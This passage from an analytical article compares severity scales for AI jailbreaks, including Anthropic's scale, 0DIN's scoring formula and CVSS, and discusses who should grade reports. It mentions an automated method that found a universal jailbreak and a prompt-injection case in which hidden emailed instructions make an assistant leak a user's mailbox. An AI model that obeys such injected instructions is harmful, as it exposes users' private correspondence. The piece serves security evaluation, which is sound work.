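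A rating also needs a date. Tom's Hardware points out that a zero given in 2026 probably won't mean the same as one given in 2028.

### Who gives the marks

Anthropic reviews reports about Fable 5 through its programme on HackerOne, so it can end up grading failures of its own product. Resilient Cyber compares this to a software vendor that maintains its own vulnerability scores. A developer has a reason to prefer low scores, and a zero for capability gain alone is enough to end the process. That score also depends on tests of rival models that the developer may have chosen and run itself, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

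In reply, Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, and it has asked academics, governments and the rest of the industry to criticise it. That invitation is welcome, but it concerns the wording of the rules rather than who applies them. The Forum's framework gives companies a common standard, though those same companies are the Forum's members.

Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to move to an independent body such as OWASP, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and rate it. Government testers would have no product to defend, but they may have other interests, as some critics suspected in the Fable 5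 dispute. Publishing the reasons for each rating would help whoever does the grading.

Honest graders can also disagree. If one grader scores each of four axes a point higher than another does, their totals differ by four. Discoverability is especially hard to judge. In the Fable 5 table, it accounts for half of the gap between the two totals, because a privately reported technique can also be one that anybody might stumble on. Automated searches make discoverability harder to judge. CNAS describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute, published in February 2026, that gradually improves an attack using only the model's responses. Two months later, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A technique that would once have taken months of specialist work may therefore deserve a discoverability score above zero.

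FAR.AI's method of estimating what an attacker would have to spend could give this axis a firmer basis. For the other axes, the simplest check would be to have several people score the same reports independently and publish how often their scores agree.

*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, makes a good case for using a scale despite these problems. Many papers on jailbreaks report only how many prompts from a standard list succeeded. A developer can learn more about the danger from even a rough rating of capability gain than from that success rate.

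### Content outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyber misuse. Capability gain would also be a useful measure for biological and chemical weapons, but it works badly for most other forbidden content. A fake nude of a classmate might score zero because a "nudify" app could have made it, and information about suicide methods might score zero because it is easy to find, although both can do serious harm.

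0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, has a scale with wider coverage. According to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, it includes illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates the score as follows:

> Score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *R* + 0.30 × *F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *R* is the share of subjects it works on, and *F* measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average *F* of 80%, so its score is 6.95 out of 10.

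Different graders should get similar results from this formula, because most of it is counting. But it has no term for how dangerous the content is or whether the user could get it elsewhere. A jailbreak that reproduces a copyrighted book could score as high as one that explains how to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak that affects more companies also gets a higher 0DIN score, but it can rate lower on a capability gain scale, because the user could get the same help from other models.

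### Why a leaked mailbox doesn't fit

Suppose a stranger emails hidden instructions to an AI assistant, and it sends back one user's entire mailbox. On the CJS scale, a grader would first ask how much this lets the attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Criminals have stolen mailboxes with fake login pages for decades, so the answer could be zero, and scoring would stop. If the method is a variant of a known one, as Willison considered EchoLeak, that would also count against a high score, even though the user loses as much as earlier victims did.

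The other axes don't help either. Breadth counts targets and kinds of attack, so it would rise if the method worked on many assistants, but not if the mailbox belonged to a doctor with thousands of patients. No axis takes into account whether the person whose mail leaked had consented, so a jailbreak would get the same score whether a researcher used it to extract the contents of a test account or a thief used it to take a stranger's medical correspondence.

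CVSS suits this case much better because its Base score reflects how much confidential data a flaw exposes and whether the victim had to do anything. EchoLeak scored so high for these reasons. The Forum's advice to use standard cybersecurity ratings for jailbreaks that score zero partly addresses the problem. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum presents its scale as a measure of privacy breaches.

The same wording can still cause both kinds of failure. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's live systems in the same way. It recommends that ratings account for what data the model can reach and what it can do without human approval. Until they do, a company needs to rate the two effects separately. If a jailbreak makes a mail assistant write a textbook exploit and hand over another customer's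 messages, the exploit may be rated CJS-0, but the company should treat the leak as an emergency.
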